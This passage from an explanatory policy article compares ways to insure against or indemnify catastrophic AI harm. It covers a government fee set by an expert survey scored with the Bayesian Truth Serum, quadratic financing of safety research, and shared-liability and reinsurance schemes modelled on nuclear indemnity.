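The nuclear precedent is not encouraging. The government's old indemnity fee was a reactor's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller reactor. The Department of Energy still indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident. It relies on fines and criminal penalties to keep them careful, but it can't fine a nonprofit contractor more than the contractor's management fee.

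Trout would base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts, most of them independent but including the developers. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and the experts would estimate how likely they were. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people both for their own answer and for how many others they expect to give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

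information score = log(actual share / predicted share)

If 20% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but the experts had predicted that only 10% would say so, that answer scores log 2. In theory, truthful answers score best if people expect most others to be truthful. Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so Trout suggests leaving out each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. He would also fine respondents who coordinate their answers.

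For the developer in the worked example, a fair yearly fee for the $150 billion it couldn't pay would be $3 billion. If the fee reflected its own conduct, halving the risk would save $1.5 billion in fees and $0.5 billion in expected losses, so it would buy the safety measure. But one of Trout's sample survey questions is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, which covers a class of models rather than one company's precautions. If five similar developers paid a fee based on their average risk, one that halved its own risk would lower the average only from 2% to 1.8%. It would save $0.3 billion in fees and $0.5 billion in expected losses, which isn't enough to justify buying the safety measure. The survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need to know what precautions each was taking.

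Trout wants to spend the fees on safety research and add public money to what developers contribute. Under his formula, known as quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, but two companies could exploit it by secretly agreeing to fund each other's projects.

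Money spent on research isn't available for victims, so taxpayers would still have to pay after a disaster. Trout replies that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe, so they may as well charge for the risk they already carry. The fee would also discourage training runs that risk harm too large for anyone to compensate, including human extinction.

### Who watches whom

The four schemes depend on different people to notice a careless company.

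| Scheme | Who watches | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Insurers, other operators and a federal regulator | Harm above $16.3 billion for a one-reactor accident, unless Congress pays |
| Friedman's shared liability | Rival developers | Harm beyond the members' combined assets, and harm from outsiders |
| Developers' mutual | The mutual's inspectors and other members | Harm beyond the mutual's funds and the developer's own assets |
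| Trout's government indemnity | Surveyed experts and a government agency | Harm too large for any government to compensate |

A country could combine these approaches. Friedman notes that his rule could be added to commercial insurance, which would raise the threshold at which rivals have to pay. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers for AI: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the rarest disasters.

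Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, whereas the nuclear industry's shared charge begins only when an accident is too large for ordinary insurance. If AI developers shared the cost of one another's everyday failures and the government paid for disasters, developers would watch each other more closely for everyday failures than for disasters, even though disasters matter more.
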